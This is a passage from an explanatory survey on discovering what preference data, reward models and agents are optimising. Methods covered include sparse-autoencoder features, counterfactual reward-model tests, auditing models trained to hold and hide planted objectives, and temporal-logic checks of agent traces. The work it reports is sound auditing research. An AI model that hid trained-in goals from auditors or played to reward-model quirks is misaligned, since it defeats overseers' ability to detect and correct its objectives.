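The network finds its features without seeing the choices, which enter only in the last step. For each feature j, a logistic regression estimates

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

where σ turns any number into a probability and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because people like longer answers. The weight βⱼ then measures how strongly the feature goes with being chosen.

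Together, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on five of the datasets. A reward model, which offers no explanation, reached 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on the LMArena dataset, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

In one dataset, Community Alignment, people also explained why they chose a response, in notes that were not given to the method. A language model classified 60.4% of 5,000 explanations as matching at least one of the four features active for that pair of responses. With four random inactive features, the rate was still 33.3%, so many of the matches may be loose. Three outside researchers also rated 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

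Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from their method with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. In total, 43 of the 50 features were significant predictors, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did not capture a preference among LMArena users for responses that comply with harmful requests, but they did capture broader qualities, such as answering the question directly. Both lists contributed significant predictors when combined in one regression, so an observer could use them together.

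The network doesn't need the choices, so it can also show what a dataset can't measure. For example, if the two responses in every pair are equally flattering, the choices contain no evidence about whether people like flattery.

### Features that accompany the real one

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than others. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, so people seem to have disliked answers that brought up something they hadn't asked about. A dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, because 75% of the people described themselves as center or left-leaning.

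"Irrelevant to the question" depends on both the prompt and the response, but the autoencoder received only the responses. It could represent sustainability directly, but it could represent irrelevance only to the extent that the prompt could be inferred from the response. The boxes in the section on learned regions had a similar problem representing the distance between the character and the coin. A reward model trained on these choices might penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

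Changing a response and rescoring it can help distinguish features that affect the score from features that merely occur alongside them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reward models, which an observer can query as often as necessary. A language model called the explainer sees two responses that the reward model has scored and proposes predicates that might account for the difference. For each predicate, a program rewrites the lower-scoring response to add the behavior the predicate describes and the higher-scoring one to remove it, changing as little else as possible. The predicate passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He and colleagues then train the explainer to favor predicates that pass.

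The table shows the results for one reward model. The small explainer, Qwen3-4B, had first learned from examples that GPT-4o wrote.

| Explainer | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B before training on test results | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on test results | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Training the explainer helped a great deal, but more than half of its proposals still failed at least one test. On two other reward models, its predicates passed both tests 41% of the time for one model and 43% for the other. These failure rates are a reason to distrust methods that accept a plausible explanation without an experiment.

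Passing both tests doesn't prove that the predicate affects the reward model's score either. A rewrite that adds a remark about sustainability also makes the response longer, and the reward model may be reacting to the length. An irrelevant predicate will also pass both tests a quarter of the time if any change in the right direction counts and irrelevant edits are equally likely to raise or lower the score.

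### Recovering an objective that researchers planted

Nobody knows all the reasons behind people's choices, so it is hard to check whether a discovered predicate is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately training an objective into a model and then trying to find it.

*Diff Mining* (2026) uses a model that other researchers built for an auditing game. They trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining looks at differences in logits, the scores that language models give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and lists the tokens that stand out. Some of these tokens matched planted beliefs about recipes, the programming languages Swift and Scala, and responses in Hindi. Several top tokens were "AI", which pointed to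 the theme that all 52 beliefs share. The beliefs it revealed varied with the collection of text used.

A token suggests a predicate but doesn't fully specify it. The researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of 52 beliefs. An observer without the list who saw a token connected with recipes would have to guess whether the model favored recipes, avoided them or added chocolate to them.

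*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) starts from a model's internal activity. The researchers gave each of two models three planted objectives: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They set aside the activity that could be explained by features shared with a panel of reference models, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the rest. The texts that most strongly activated the top features contained phrases that named the objective, such as "signature mousse cakes". Suppressing these features reduced the planted behavior from its maximum to zero, which is good evidence that they help cause it.

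However, the researchers ranked the features by how much more active they were on prompts that brought out the objective than on control prompts. An observer who doesn't know the objective has no such prompts. All three objectives also come with distinctive words. A model that flatters its users would be a harder test because flattery has no distinctive words.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other tools are better for acting on known ones. The planted objectives fit that argument, though someone knew where to look.

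### Adding order in time

These discovery methods list or weigh predicates but don't learn temporal structure. They treat a response as a single step, like a label trace of length one. An observer could write the order of events into the predicate, as in "the agent confirmed payment before shipping", but the judge would then have to do the temporal reasoning.

Language models are unreliable at this, as Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found in controlled experiments. Accuracy fell as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. They therefore divide the work. A language model labels each step with plain-language propositions, and a program checks the labels against an LTL formula. For the rule *not ship until paid*, the program does one of three things after each step:

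- if the label contains *paid*, the rule is satisfied;
- if it contains *ship* but not *paid*, the agent has broken the rule;
- if it contains neither, the same rule applies to the remaining steps.

With this division, even small models used as labelers matched or beat leading models that judged whole records on their own. But users supply the formulas, as they do in *AgentLTL* (2026), another temporal language for checking agents that use software tools.

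*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) learns the automaton's structure instead, but takes the symbols from fixed rules, such as the name of the tool an agent calls. Each automaton has one node per symbol plus an initial node, so its current node records only the most recent symbol. In the office gridworld, such an automaton would no longer record that the agent had picked up coffee once the agent stepped onto an empty cell.

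Cho and colleagues don't claim to recover the true machine, because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that examples of a system's behavior are not generally enough to identify it. A machine that allows every possible sequence fits any set of examples, and only a sequence known to be impossible could rule it out. In one set of customer-service tasks, a single machine built from the runs of four language models fitted each model perfectly, so it evidently describes the tools and tasks more than any one model's goal.

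In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) combine invented symbols with learned temporal structure. They recorded a language-model agent doing security tests, with 20 runs for each of 12 target machines. A language model reads the runs, proposes categories for the agent's actions and observations, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step. An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the sequences of labels in a tree and merges nodes whose continuations are statistically similar. The result is a Markov chain, a diagram with a probability on each arrow. Unlike the machines of Cho and colleagues, it can have several nodes with the same label, so the current node can encode more than the last step.

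In one scenario, the chain showed that after finding the information it needed, the agent finished the task immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know exactly why it kept exploring. A Markov chain gives the probability of each next step, but it doesn't distinguish steps that serve the agent's goal from habits and mistakes. To infer the goal, an observer would have to use the same invented labels in a method that searches for formulas or reward machines.
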